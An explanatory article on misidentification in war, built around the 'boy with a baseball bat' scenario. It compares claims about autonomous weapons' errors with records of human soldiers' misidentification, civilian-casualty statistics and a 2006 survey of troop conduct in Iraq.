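# Machine and human misidentification in war: the "boy with a baseball bat" problem

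## The scenario and the terms needed to judge it

The "boy with a baseball bat" problem concerns misidentification in war, which means mistaking a person or object for something else, usually a civilian or a friend for an enemy. In the scenario, a targeting system detects a boy walking through a contested town with a baseball bat. It labels him a man with a rifle, and a weapon kills him. The case is an illustration rather than a reported incident. Its wording has no known author, but writers on military robots have used similar cases since at least 2008.

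The boy with a baseball bat is an example used in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Critics of these weapons argue that machines make errors that people do not, and that any soldier who looked at the boy would see a boy. Defenders argue that machines avoid errors that people make, because soldiers kill the wrong people out of rage, fear and exhaustion, and software has none of these. Both claims can be true, since a machine without rage could still shoot a child for holding a bat, and a soldier who never mistook a bat for a rifle could still fire in panic. Even proving both claims would not show whether soldiers or machines kill more civilians by mistake.

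Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey puts the critics' claim most bluntly in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), writing that a machine can go wrong "in a way that no human ever would". The sentence follows a passage about weighing civilian deaths against military gain, and Sharkey attaches no example or test to it. Other critics' arguments do not depend on machines making errors that humans would not. The Conversation's *UN fails to agree on killer robot ban as nations pour billions* asks whether autonomous weapons could tell hostile soldiers from 12-year-olds with toy guns, then acknowledges that people make such errors too. It objects to the scale of machine error, because a single targeting algorithm running across a whole continent could repeat one mistake far faster than individual soldiers could.

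The roboticist Ronald Arkin, one of the best-known defenders, is cautious. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, which draws on research at Georgia Tech's robot laboratory, argues only that robots which harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do "may be possible". Gordon Johnson, formerly of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, was breezier, telling the New York Times that robots feel no hunger or fear and never forget orders. Sharkey quotes the remark and replies that the same is true of a landmine and of his washing machine. His reply is partly fair. Freedom from fear removes one cause of bad shooting, but it does not enable a machine to identify the right target.

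### From ice cream to toy guns

Sharkey's *Robots at war*, an article in the Winter 2008 newsletter of the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility, describes an early scenario similar to the bat one. A child in an urban war zone points her ice cream at a robot, offering to share it, and the robot shoots her. As in the bat scenario, the robot's only error is misidentifying the object. Sharkey uses the case to support his statement that robots of the time could not even tell weapons from other objects.

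The closest published scenario is more complicated. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, and Paul Bello, a computer scientist, described the original in a 2012 book chapter on robotic warfare, and Human Rights Watch adapted it the same year in *The Case Against Killer Robots*. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. In this telling, a human soldier could identify with the mother's fear and the children's game, recognise that nobody means any harm, and would hold fire. A fully autonomous weapon might register only a person running towards it and two armed individuals, and might attack.

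The scenario assumes that the machine fails in two ways. First, its sensors and software mistake toys for guns and don't detect that children are holding them, which better equipment might fix. Second, the machine doesn't recognise that the running and shouting are part of a game. Human Rights Watch considers this the more serious failure because telling a fighter from a civilian often requires working out what a person intends, which it says only a being with emotions can do. It quotes Guarini and Bello, who write that a system without emotion could not predict what others will feel or do "based on its own states". That argument rules out prediction by reasoning from one's own feelings, but it leaves open whether a program could learn from many recorded examples how frightened parents move and sound. The organisation says that no technological fix could solve the problem, but it relies on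 scholars' judgement and offers no test comparing a machine with a person.

The assumptions about the soldier are easier to miss. He is close enough to see the toys and hear the mother, he understands her words or at least her tone, he has a few seconds to spare, and he is not badly frightened. His advantage shrinks if any of these is untrue. The wording also matters, because the soldier *would* hold fire while the machine *might* attack, so the scenario compares a soldier in good conditions with a machine that fails.

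Real people have mistaken harmless objects for weapons. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a toy-gun scenario in which a police drone searches an abandoned building where a group is playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. The drone finds a woman shooting at a man who holds a rifle, and fires its Taser at her. The paper adds that such apparent threats also deceive people, citing three police officers in Sweden who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun. One police shooting cannot show how often soldiers make this error, but it is enough to refute the strongest version of the critics' claim, that no human would ever take a harmless object for a weapon.

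An episode from Afghanistan gives the critics some support, although it is not quite a case of misidentification. Pulse's opinion piece *Are you ready for weapons that call their own shots?* retells how Paul Scharre, who later wrote a book on autonomous weapons, was leading a group of US Army Rangers near the Pakistani border when they saw a goatherd with a radio, probably reporting their position to the Taliban. The rules of war allowed the Rangers to shoot an informant, but they saw that the goatherd was a girl and did not shoot. A machine might have correctly labelled her an enemy informant and killed her. The Rangers had a reason to spare someone whom, on this account, the law let them kill, and a machine could lack that reason however well it recognised people and objects.

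Some defenders of the weapons reject such scenarios altogether. The Daily Signal's *We Shouldn't Be So Worried About Killer Robots* (2015) objects that campaigners concoct worst cases about children, whereas the United States was designing its systems to attack tank formations and warships in deserts, rural areas and open seas. The problem of the boy with a bat would not arise in the open ocean. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) answers this argument with the history of cluster munitions. Their proponents used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The precedent does not prove that autonomous weapons will spread to towns in the same way, but it shows that a designer's intention is a weak guarantee of where a weapon will be used, so it is worth asking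 what the machine would do with the boy.

### The terms, applied to the boy

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, defines them as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention after activation. In the boy's case, a commander sends the weapon into the town, and the weapon then finds the boy, labels him and fires without any person looking at him first.

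A decision-support system is software that finds or ranks possible targets for people, who decide on the attack. A speaker in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* says such systems combine satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications and then recommend targets, in some cases with the help of large language models. In this version of the scenario, the software makes the same mistake and marks the boy on a screen as an armed man, but an officer has a chance to catch the error before approving or refusing the strike.

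People dispute how good that chance is, and the border between the two kinds of system depends on it. The same speaker doubts how much oversight there is. Human Rights Watch distinguishes weapons with a human "in the loop", which fire only on a person's command, from those with a human "on the loop", whose operator can override them, and those "out of the loop", which need no human input. It counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. Even a single machine can be hard to classify. South Korea installed the SGR-1 sentry gun for testing along its border with the North in 2010. The gun can detect a person two miles away by day and fires only on a human command, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Jordan Schneider introduces an interview with Michael Horowitz, a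 former Pentagon official who oversaw the office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons. Schneider remarks that the genuine risks lie less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. If Schneider is right, software that only advises endangers the boy as much as a weapon that fires by itself.

Both kinds of system may contain a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of labels. If the labels are "armed person", "unarmed person" and "vehicle", the program has no label for a child on his way to a game and will put him under one of the three. It may also be impossible to find out why it chose that label. A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a program that has learned to sort drawings into shoes and non-shoes, where nobody may be able to work out which features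 of a drawing determined the result. With the boy, it might be the length of the bat, the way he rests it on his shoulder, or something in the street behind him. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, which reports on a study by a United Nations institute, concludes that whoever designs such a machine accepts that it will make some errors but doesn't know exactly what they will be.

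A classifier can make two kinds of error about a target. A false positive labels a civilian, friend or harmless object a target, as when the classifier mistakes the boy for an armed man. A false negative labels a real target harmless. If the classifier mistakes a man with a rifle for a boy with a bat, the man may kill the soldiers he is about to shoot at. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a weapon that never fires produces no false positives but misses every real target. Commanders face the same trade-off when they decide how certain a soldier must be before firing. The scenarios about children are almost entirely about false positives, but an army has to care about both kinds of error, so a low rate of one means little without the rate of the other.

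Distinction is the rule in the law of war that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Human Rights Watch calls it arguably the bedrock principle of that law. The boy is a civilian, and the rule protects him whatever he is carrying, unless he takes a direct part in the fighting. States have not agreed on what counts as a direct part. When fighters wear no uniform, soldiers have to judge people largely by their conduct.

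A correct label for the object does not settle whether an attack is lawful. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Scharre says that whether a person in a combat zone is holding a rifle or a rake has a correct answer, and that people could probably build machines to make that sort of decision someday. Whether the person is a lawful target is a separate question. Sharkey argues that no one can currently program a machine to answer it, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. He gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars, and dives on the radar if there is no match. Even when the Harpy identifies a radar correctly, it cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

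### Four ways to hit the wrong person

Somebody can kill the boy without mistaking his bat for a rifle. The possible causes of his death require different evidence, so they need separate treatment.

The observer may misperceive the scene, either by mistaking the bat for a rifle or by not noticing the boy at all. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) divides human errors that harm civilians along these lines, into mistaking civilians for combatants and missing signs that civilians are present.

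The observer may also see correctly but infer the wrong intent. For example, he may recognise a boy with a bat but conclude that the boy means to attack a checkpoint because he is running towards it. The mother in the toy-gun scenario could be misjudged in the same way. Human Rights Watch expects machines to keep improving at sensing and processing but still doubts their ability to judge intent, because people reveal it through tone of voice, facial expression and body language, whose meaning depends on the situation.

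In other attacks, the information about a place or person is wrong before anyone looks at the boy. For example, an intelligence file lists his family's house as an enemy command post, and the crew hits the house they were told to hit. An attack can also involve both wrong information and a failure to recognise what is there. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* finds a pattern of two errors in attacks such as the American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and the Saudi-led strikes on several hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals were on the No Strike List, the register of places that forces must not attack, but the checks that should have protected them failed. The attackers also failed to recognise the buildings as hospitals, or to notice the red crescent that marked them.

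Finally, a soldier may know that the boy is a civilian and shoot him anyway. Unlike seeing wrongly, misjudging intent or acting on wrong information, this is deliberate killing rather than a mistake, and better identification would not prevent it.

A machine cannot itself commit this last wrong. Human Rights Watch explains that a crime consists of an act and a mental state, and a weapon could perform the act but would lack the mental state. People could still design a machine to kill civilians or send one out to do it. In 2012, Human Rights Watch warned that emotionless robots would suit a dictator who wanted to crush his own people, because he would not have to fear that they would turn on him. Replacing soldiers with emotionless weapons removes those who would kill for revenge, but also those who would refuse an order to kill.

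The defenders' argument about rage often concerns deliberate killing. A soldier who shoots the boy to avenge a dead friend may have identified him correctly, in which case the crime counts as a civilian death but not as a misidentification. Fear and exhaustion, however, can cause misidentification by making a soldier see a rifle that is not there or mistake a boy's running for an attack.

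## Girls cutting grass taken for armed men: the record of human misidentification

Soldiers have made an error much like the one in the bat scenario. On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in the mountains of Kunar, in eastern Afghanistan, watched four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. One appeared to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander judged the group an imminent threat and approved an attack in self-defence. An hour later the district police told the unit that it had killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged between 6 and 17. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles. *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), a study of lessons from recent wars for autonomous weapons, describes the attack. CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses, is a research organisation that works for the American military.

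Enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for the past week and had earlier used a position near that ridge, so the soldiers expected another attack and thought the group might be improving a fighting position. They also noticed that nobody wore a headscarf, as Afghan women traditionally do, and concluded that all four were men, but the girls were using their scarves to carry the grass. CNA mentions no attempt to get a closer look or to ask the district police who was on the ridge. The soldiers may also have miscounted, since they saw four people and hit five.

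*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), a lessons-learned paper for the US Joint Staff, recommends sniper scopes and other long-range optics for telling long-handled tools from weapons. Better optics might have saved the girl in Kunar, but they would not have helped in another of CNA's cases. In February 2010 a bomb hit an Afghan army vehicle, gunmen opened fire from a nearby compound, and American snipers joined the Afghan soldiers in fighting them. A few minutes later the snipers saw a man in a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. He climbed out still holding it, and they shot him dead. The Afghan police posted with the snipers then realised that he was a local farmer. CNA does not report that anyone asked the police about him before the shot. The 2013 paper notes that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer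 civilian casualties than those that foreign forces ran alone, although the two kinds of operation may also have differed in danger.

In the worst of CNA's three civilian cases, a US drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them, so haste cannot explain the mistake. Early on 21 February 2010, in Uruzgan province, a US Special Forces team was waiting for daylight when it received intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. The Predator drone's crew saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed that these were the attackers. While the crew watched, the SUVs changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, met a pickup truck and moved off to about 12 kilometres from the team. The helicopters then fired missiles at the vehicles and rockets at individuals, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped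 when they saw people running away in bright clothes of the kind Afghan women wear.

Imagery analysts elsewhere had been watching the same video and had reported children. They could reach the ground team only through the Predator crew, who described the scene more aggressively than the analysts did, and the team never learned about the children. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes the sensor operator saying that all the passengers in the pickup had a cold spot on their chests in the infrared picture. The pilot answered that Afghans wrapped things in their clothes so that a crew could not identify the objects. By that reasoning, the passengers were suspect whether or not a weapon was visible. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

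Other forces have watched for longer and still seen weapons that were not there. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, reports that the American-led coalition watched a building in Raqqa, Syria, for six hours in December 2016 before striking it and killing at least seven civilians. The coalition had wrongly judged that they were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, American forces mistook a person for an object. Azmat Khan's investigation for the New York Times, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes how they saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into an ISIS fighting position and bombed the building. Analysts in Qatar later reviewed the 17 minutes of grainy footage on a 62-inch screen and concluded that the object was a child.

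Soldiers in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed to threaten them and learned only afterwards that the victims were mentally ill or impaired. CNA uses cases like these to challenge an assumption it encountered at the 2017 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. One observer there worried that a machine would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill, and seemed to assume that a soldier would. CNA picked its cases to show that people are fallible, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. They do show that the calm soldier in the toy-gun scenario poorly represents soldiers watching a distant ridge after a week of attacks.

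### Several observers with one wrong belief

Asking someone else helps only if that person can be right when the first observer is wrong. On 28 March 2003, near Basra in Iraq, the pilots of two American A-10 attack aircraft saw something orange on a convoy. They knew it might be an identification panel, which friendly vehicles carry to prevent mistaken attacks, and asked their controller whether any friendly forces were in the area. The controller said they were well clear of friendly forces. The pilots decided that the orange object was a rocket, the kind of target they expected to find, and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four. Unlike the soldiers in Kunar, the pilots had checked, but their controller was also wrong about where friendly forces were.

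*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), written for the Modern War Institute at West Point, is a first-hand account of such an error. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. They were twenty hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

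Agreement among three sources normally counts as strong evidence. If each of three observers is wrong one time in ten, and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand. But if a single cause misleads all of them, they could all be wrong one time in ten, and the second and third reports add nothing to the first. Such errors, whether made by people or machines, are called correlated errors. Ramos does not say what misled his men. One plausible cause is that they knew about the intercepts and so were ready to take any movement for the enemy. The intercepts may even have been accurate, since fighters could have been closing in while the people at that spot were Rangers. The Rangers' shared mistake resembled the mass-repeated error that critics of autonomous weapons fear, but it was confined to one mountainside.

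Ramos still wants people to keep the decision to kill. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. Close combat on the ground is different, he argues, because a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or about to shoot. Soldiers work out which it is from context, behaviour and social cues. A computer compares pixels with learned patterns and produces a probability, which he thinks is no substitute for understanding the scene. He rejects the idea, which he attributes to Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt among others, that more data and computing power will overcome this limitation. He would welcome a machine as an adviser, though, and thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might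 have changed the outcome in Khowst.

Ramos's own case supports the proposal for an adviser better than it supports the claim about judgement. The soldiers in Kunar also inferred intent from context and behaviour, but wrongly. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan are better evidence for the claim, because they understood what the bright clothes meant and stopped. A handful of incidents cannot show whether human judgement prevents more of these killings than it causes, because that depends on how often each happens.

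### What share of civilian casualties comes from misidentification

CNA has studied the question for longer than most. Its analysts began by reconstructing friendly fire incidents from investigation reports, the digital records of combat systems and press coverage. They then used the same method to study civilian casualties, first in Iraq and from 2009 in Afghanistan, where they added information from civil society groups when they had it. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, put the total at about 2,000 incidents, including some in Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

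Lewis and Ilachinski divide accidental harm into misidentification and collateral damage, in which forces hit civilians while attacking a real military target. Misidentification can come from misperception, when people's appearance or behaviour makes them look like a threat, as in Kunar. It can also come from misassociation, when forces attach true information about an enemy to the wrong people. For example, drone operators tracking a known fighter's car might start following a civilian's car without noticing the switch. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* splits the causes further, into 12 pathways to harm, and CNA (2024) lists cognitive bias and false assumptions among four general types of failure.

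The 2018 study reports that about half of the known civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan occurred because the forces mistook civilians for the enemy. The figure leaves out civilians killed or injured by the Taliban and other forces. Lewis and Ilachinski also write "about half", but they are counting incidents, not casualties. The two measures can differ because one air strike can kill dozens of people, while a sniper's mistake usually kills one.

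Many victims are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, which calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, says reliable numbers began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. Other deaths could easily have gone unrecorded. War on the Rocks reports that an American soldier shot dead a man called Mohamed. The soldier's company commander thought that Mohamed and his son were planting a bomb. The press, campaign groups and Congress took no notice, and the death is on record because a senior commander ordered an internal investigation.

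In Iraq, most of the early errors concerned intent. Lewis and Ilachinski report that American soldiers at checkpoints or in convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 by firing on people who seemed threatening. Drivers often missed the soldiers' warnings in the dust. Some soldiers used green lasers to tell drivers to stop, but the drivers took green to mean go. The soldiers could see the cars clearly but misread why they kept coming, and shot at them.

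The figures from the later air war against ISIS are very different. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the cases credible. According to the Pentagon's records, misidentification was involved in only 4 percent of cases, or about nine if that is a percentage of the 216. Reporters also visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and some three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. Misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents at these sites and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. This sample may not represent the whole air war either, because the reporters found both the exact place and surviving witnesses in only 35 of the credible cases.

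Part of the gap between 4 and 17 percent probably comes from the way the military investigated. Across 1,311 assessments, its investigators visited a strike site only once and interviewed survivors or witnesses only twice. A crew that mistakes civilians for fighters will also report the dead as fighters. In July 2016, American forces bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. Villagers told the Times that ISIS had not been near the four houses where about 200 people were sheltering, and the newspaper concluded that more than 120 civilians had died. The military accepted only that 7 to 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. If the villagers are right, the Pentagon's records count most of the civilians killed there as fighters.

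Officials inside the Pentagon also disagreed about this. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations* summarises a 2018 review, which concluded that the process for identifying targets had enough guidance and did not add to the risk for civilians. Two members of the study group objected in a footnote, pointing out that the review relied on interviews and that military personnel generally do not know about a misidentification when it happens. Because few American troops were on the ground to find out afterwards, the two expected the military to undercount such errors systematically. One of them was Larry Lewis, who also wrote the 2013 paper for the Joint Staff and co-wrote CNA's 2022 report, so much of the evidence for a high share comes from one analyst. The Times's visits support him on the undercount but don't confirm the figure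 of one half, which comes from another war with far more soldiers on the ground.

The Times separately counted strikes in which forces failed to notice civilians at all. That failure played a part in 37 percent of the credible cases it visited and in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at the sites. A strike can have several causes, so these shares overlap with those for misidentification. The 17 percent figure covers only misidentification, so it would not include a boy killed because the attacker never saw him.

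### Fratricide

Mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, known as fratricide, should be easier to count, because an army knows who its own dead are. CNA's 2018 study attributes 19 of the 109 US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003, or 17 percent, to fratricide. "Casualties" here probably means only deaths, since Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the American dead at just over 100 when Baghdad fell. The 19 and the 109 cover only Americans, so they exclude the British soldier whom the A-10s killed near Basra. The 17 percent also doesn't purely reflect human error, since one of CNA's three fratricide cases involved an automatic missile system.

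A single event can account for much of a total this small. On 23 March 2003, a company of US Marines under heavy fire in Nasiriyah called for air support, not knowing that another company had already crossed the bridge ahead. The A-10 pilots who responded were told there were no friendly forces beyond the bridge, and they made at least eight attacks on what they took for pickup trucks. When the Marines there tried to retreat, the company that had called for help told the pilots not to let them back across. CNA says American fire killed at least ten Marines. If all ten are among the 19 fratricide deaths, this one misunderstanding caused more than half of them.

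Older figures vary even more. Steinweg, a US Army colonel, notes in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* that the generally accepted figure for fratricide was less than 2 percent of friendly casualties. He reviewed medical studies and official medical reports from most 20th-century conflicts and arrived at 10 to 15 percent. He also found three different methods of calculating fratricide in data from the Army's training centres, so a percentage means little without an explanation of the method.

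Even a correct share can mislead, because it depends on how many soldiers die from other causes. If other causes had killed 360 Americans in Iraq in 2003 instead of 90, the same 19 deaths would have made up 5 percent of the total, although American forces had made the same mistakes.

### The missing denominator

The civilian figures have the same weakness, and none of them is a human error rate. To calculate how often soldiers take a civilian for an enemy, one needs to know how many civilians they looked at and judged, including all those they correctly left alone:

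false positive rate = civilians wrongly labelled as targets ÷ all civilians whom soldiers judged

Misidentification can cause the same share of civilian deaths in two places even when soldiers make mistakes at very different rates. Suppose soldiers in one province judge 10,000 civilians and kill ten of them by mistake, an error rate of 0.1 percent. In another province, soldiers judge 100 civilians and kill ten by mistake, an error rate of 10 percent. Another ten civilians in each province die as bystanders in attacks on real targets. Misidentification causes half of the civilian deaths in both provinces, but soldiers in the second are a hundred times more likely to kill a civilian they judge.

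Nobody records correct decisions not to fire. Lewis and Ilachinski describe one that closely resembles the scene in Kunar. The crew of an attack helicopter saw two people digging in a road that military forces often used, and suspected they were laying a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so they moved the helicopter to look from another angle, saw that the two were children, and did not fire. The story survives as an example of good practice. The international force in Afghanistan tracked civilian harm in a spreadsheet with entries for the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of victims, which left no place for an encounter without a victim. It is also unclear what would count as a decision not to fire, since a soldier on patrol may pass hundreds of farmers with tools and never consciously decide to spare any of them.

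CNA came closer to a rate by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the number of all strikes. Journalists have attempted a similar calculation. NPR's *'New York Times' Reporter On The Investigation Into U.S. Airstrikes In Iraq* (2017) covers an earlier 18-month investigation, for which Khan and her colleague Anand Gopal went door to door in Mosul. They found that one in five coalition air strikes on ISIS targets in Iraq killed civilians. This was 31 times the rate that the United States acknowledged, which would therefore have been about one strike in 155. These rates include every cause of civilian death, so they cannot isolate misidentification. They also leave out the times a crew considered a strike and decided against it, and they do not show how often soldiers mistook a real fighter for a civilian and let him go. Laboratory shooting studies can count both kinds of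 error because the experimenter knows which targets are harmless, but the participants are not fighting a real enemy.

A rate per strike is still useful for seeing whether a force is getting better or worse. After a strike at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures. Before an operation, planners studied normal civilian life in the area and placed snipers so that troops would rely less on bombs and artillery. This left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and kept falling, and that harm per operation also fell where they could measure it. CNA found no apparent loss of effectiveness. Human error evidently varies, so any comparison with a machine's has to specify which soldiers it covers and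 what rules they were following.

CNA's 2018 study recommends that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. The American data on human errors needed for that comparison may now get worse. In May, the internal watchdog of the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) reported that parts of the department had ended funding for its civilian harm data platform (DoW Inspector General, 2026). They had also lost or reassigned many of the people who worked on civilian harm, although the Secretary of War had announced no decision on proposals to change the programme.

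## Anger and fear: the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq

Commanders in Afghanistan reduced civilian harm by changing their procedures, but Ronald Arkin doubts that such reforms can go far enough. He thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even with training, to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle. His *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) gives six reasons why armed robots might one day do better. Some concern identification, such as whether a robot could tell the boy's bat from a rifle, and others concern conduct, such as how it would treat a boy it had correctly recognised as a civilian. Arkin lists them together, but evidence that soldiers behave cruelly does not show that they misidentify people.

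### Arkin's six reasons

Three of the reasons concern identification. Robots could carry better sensors, including radar that penetrates walls. They could combine information from many sensors and human sources faster than people can. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which a stressed person ignores or distorts whatever does not fit the expected story. Arkin says this may have contributed to an American warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Scenario fulfilment closely resembles the confirmation bias of the drone crew in Uruzgan. All three advantages are predictions, since Arkin counts software that can tell combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems" still to solve. Better sensors and faster analysis would also help a soldier who could see the results on a screen, so they are as much a reason for better equipment as for autonomous weapons.

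One of Arkin's six reasons is that a robot in a mixed unit could watch its human comrades and report violations, and its presence might deter them. Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes add that engineers could build a robot to refuse unlawful orders, but this is not among the six. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* mentions refusal only in a list of objections, which include that armies may not want to give robots the right to refuse. Software that stopped a robot from firing on anyone it had labelled a civilian would come close to refusal, and Arkin lists such limits as another unsolved problem.

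The other two reasons involve both identification and conduct. A robot has no emotions, such as the anger that might lead a soldier to hurt a civilian or the fear that might make him misread one. It also has no need to protect itself, because an army can accept losing it. A soldier who is unsure whether the boy has a rifle risks his life by waiting, but a robot can hold fire and keep looking.

Because a robot is expendable, commanders can demand more certainty before it fires, though this doesn't make it better at recognising a bat. Demanding more certainty reduces false positives but gives real gunmen more chances to shoot first. This trade is worthwhile if the gunmen can hit only the robot, but less so if the robot is guarding soldiers. The Predator crew in Uruzgan were flying their drone remotely and were in no danger, yet they were still inclined to see weapons, perhaps because they were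 trying to protect the team on the ground.

In 2010 Arkin was "convinced" that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, though not perfectly. In the later paper he still considers this attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He expects the technology to work first in wars between states and in narrow, well-defined situations, as a supplement to human soldiers. He does not expect robots to be ready soon for counterinsurgency, in which fighters hide among civilians. The example of the boy with the bat is set in a counterinsurgency, and much of Arkin's evidence comes from the conduct of soldiers who were fighting one.

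### What the troops reported

That evidence comes from the fourth survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which Harben (2007) summarises for the Army in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*. Between August and October 2006, the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Earlier surveys had covered only mental health, but commanders in Iraq asked the team to add questions about ethics to help improve training. The questionnaire was anonymous. According to *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (Cooper, Newton and Yarvis), the forms were posted to the bases, where each unit's own mental health staff handed them out.

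About 10 percent of the soldiers and Marines reported damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a non-combatant, "when not necessary". The exact share is uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives higher figures for the same 1,320 soldiers, of whom 13 percent reported damaging property and 6 percent reported hitting or kicking a non-combatant. Another 37 percent had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces.

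Many respondents were not willing to report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Human Rights First, an advocacy group, says 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines were willing. Warner and colleagues put the soldiers' share at 44 percent, and neither source explains the difference. On either figure, a large share of these killings could go unreported even when a witness knew the victim was innocent.

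Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent of each group thought that troops should treat all of them as insurgents. About a quarter said they would risk their own safety to help a non-combatant in danger. This answer supports Arkin's point about self-protection better than the figures on abuse do, because it suggests that most troops would put their own safety before a non-combatant's.

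Soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat exposure or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as soldiers without them. Troops who had lost a member of their team also reported more ethical violations. Arkin cites a 1975 study of Vietnam that found a sharper rise with combat exposure. All the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. These figures combine witnesses with participants, so they do not show how many men took part.

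The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who called anger normal in troops who had seen their friends killed. The official also said that the troops had not acted on their anger by mistreating anyone, although about one in ten had reported doing so in the 2006 survey.

### What the answers can and cannot show

A soldier can report only what he knows he did, so one who killed a farmer he took for a gunman and never learned the truth would honestly answer that he had harmed no civilians. The questions on conduct that Warner and colleagues tabulate cover insults, property damage, blows, and bending or ignoring the rules of engagement, but not shootings. The survey is therefore evidence of how soldiers treat people they know to be civilians and provides no rate of misidentification. Even the 17 percent who would treat all non-combatants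 as insurgents were rejecting the rule of distinction, not failing to recognise a civilian.

The figures could be too low, because some troops may have feared punishment despite the promise of anonymity. The words "when not necessary" also left each soldier to judge his own behaviour, so a man who thought he had good reason to kick a prisoner could answer no. The figures could also be too high for the whole force. The U.S. Army Office of the Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), the report on the following year's survey, says that both surveys mainly targeted front-line companies and did not use random samples. It adds that the ethics questions had not been validated, so there was no established way to infer actual behaviour from the answers. The researchers advised against using the survey to estimate how common misconduct was across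 the force. They considered comparisons within the sample more reliable, such as those between soldiers who had seen much combat and those who had seen little.

Those comparisons do not establish the cause. Anger might lead to abuse, but *Battlefield ethics training*, a paper on teaching ethics through field exercises, notes that the distress may also come afterwards, in people who have committed or witnessed something they believe to be wrong. Opportunity also matters. Warner and colleagues found that soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base had seen far more combat than the others. These soldiers also met civilians more often, so they had more chances to mistreat them.

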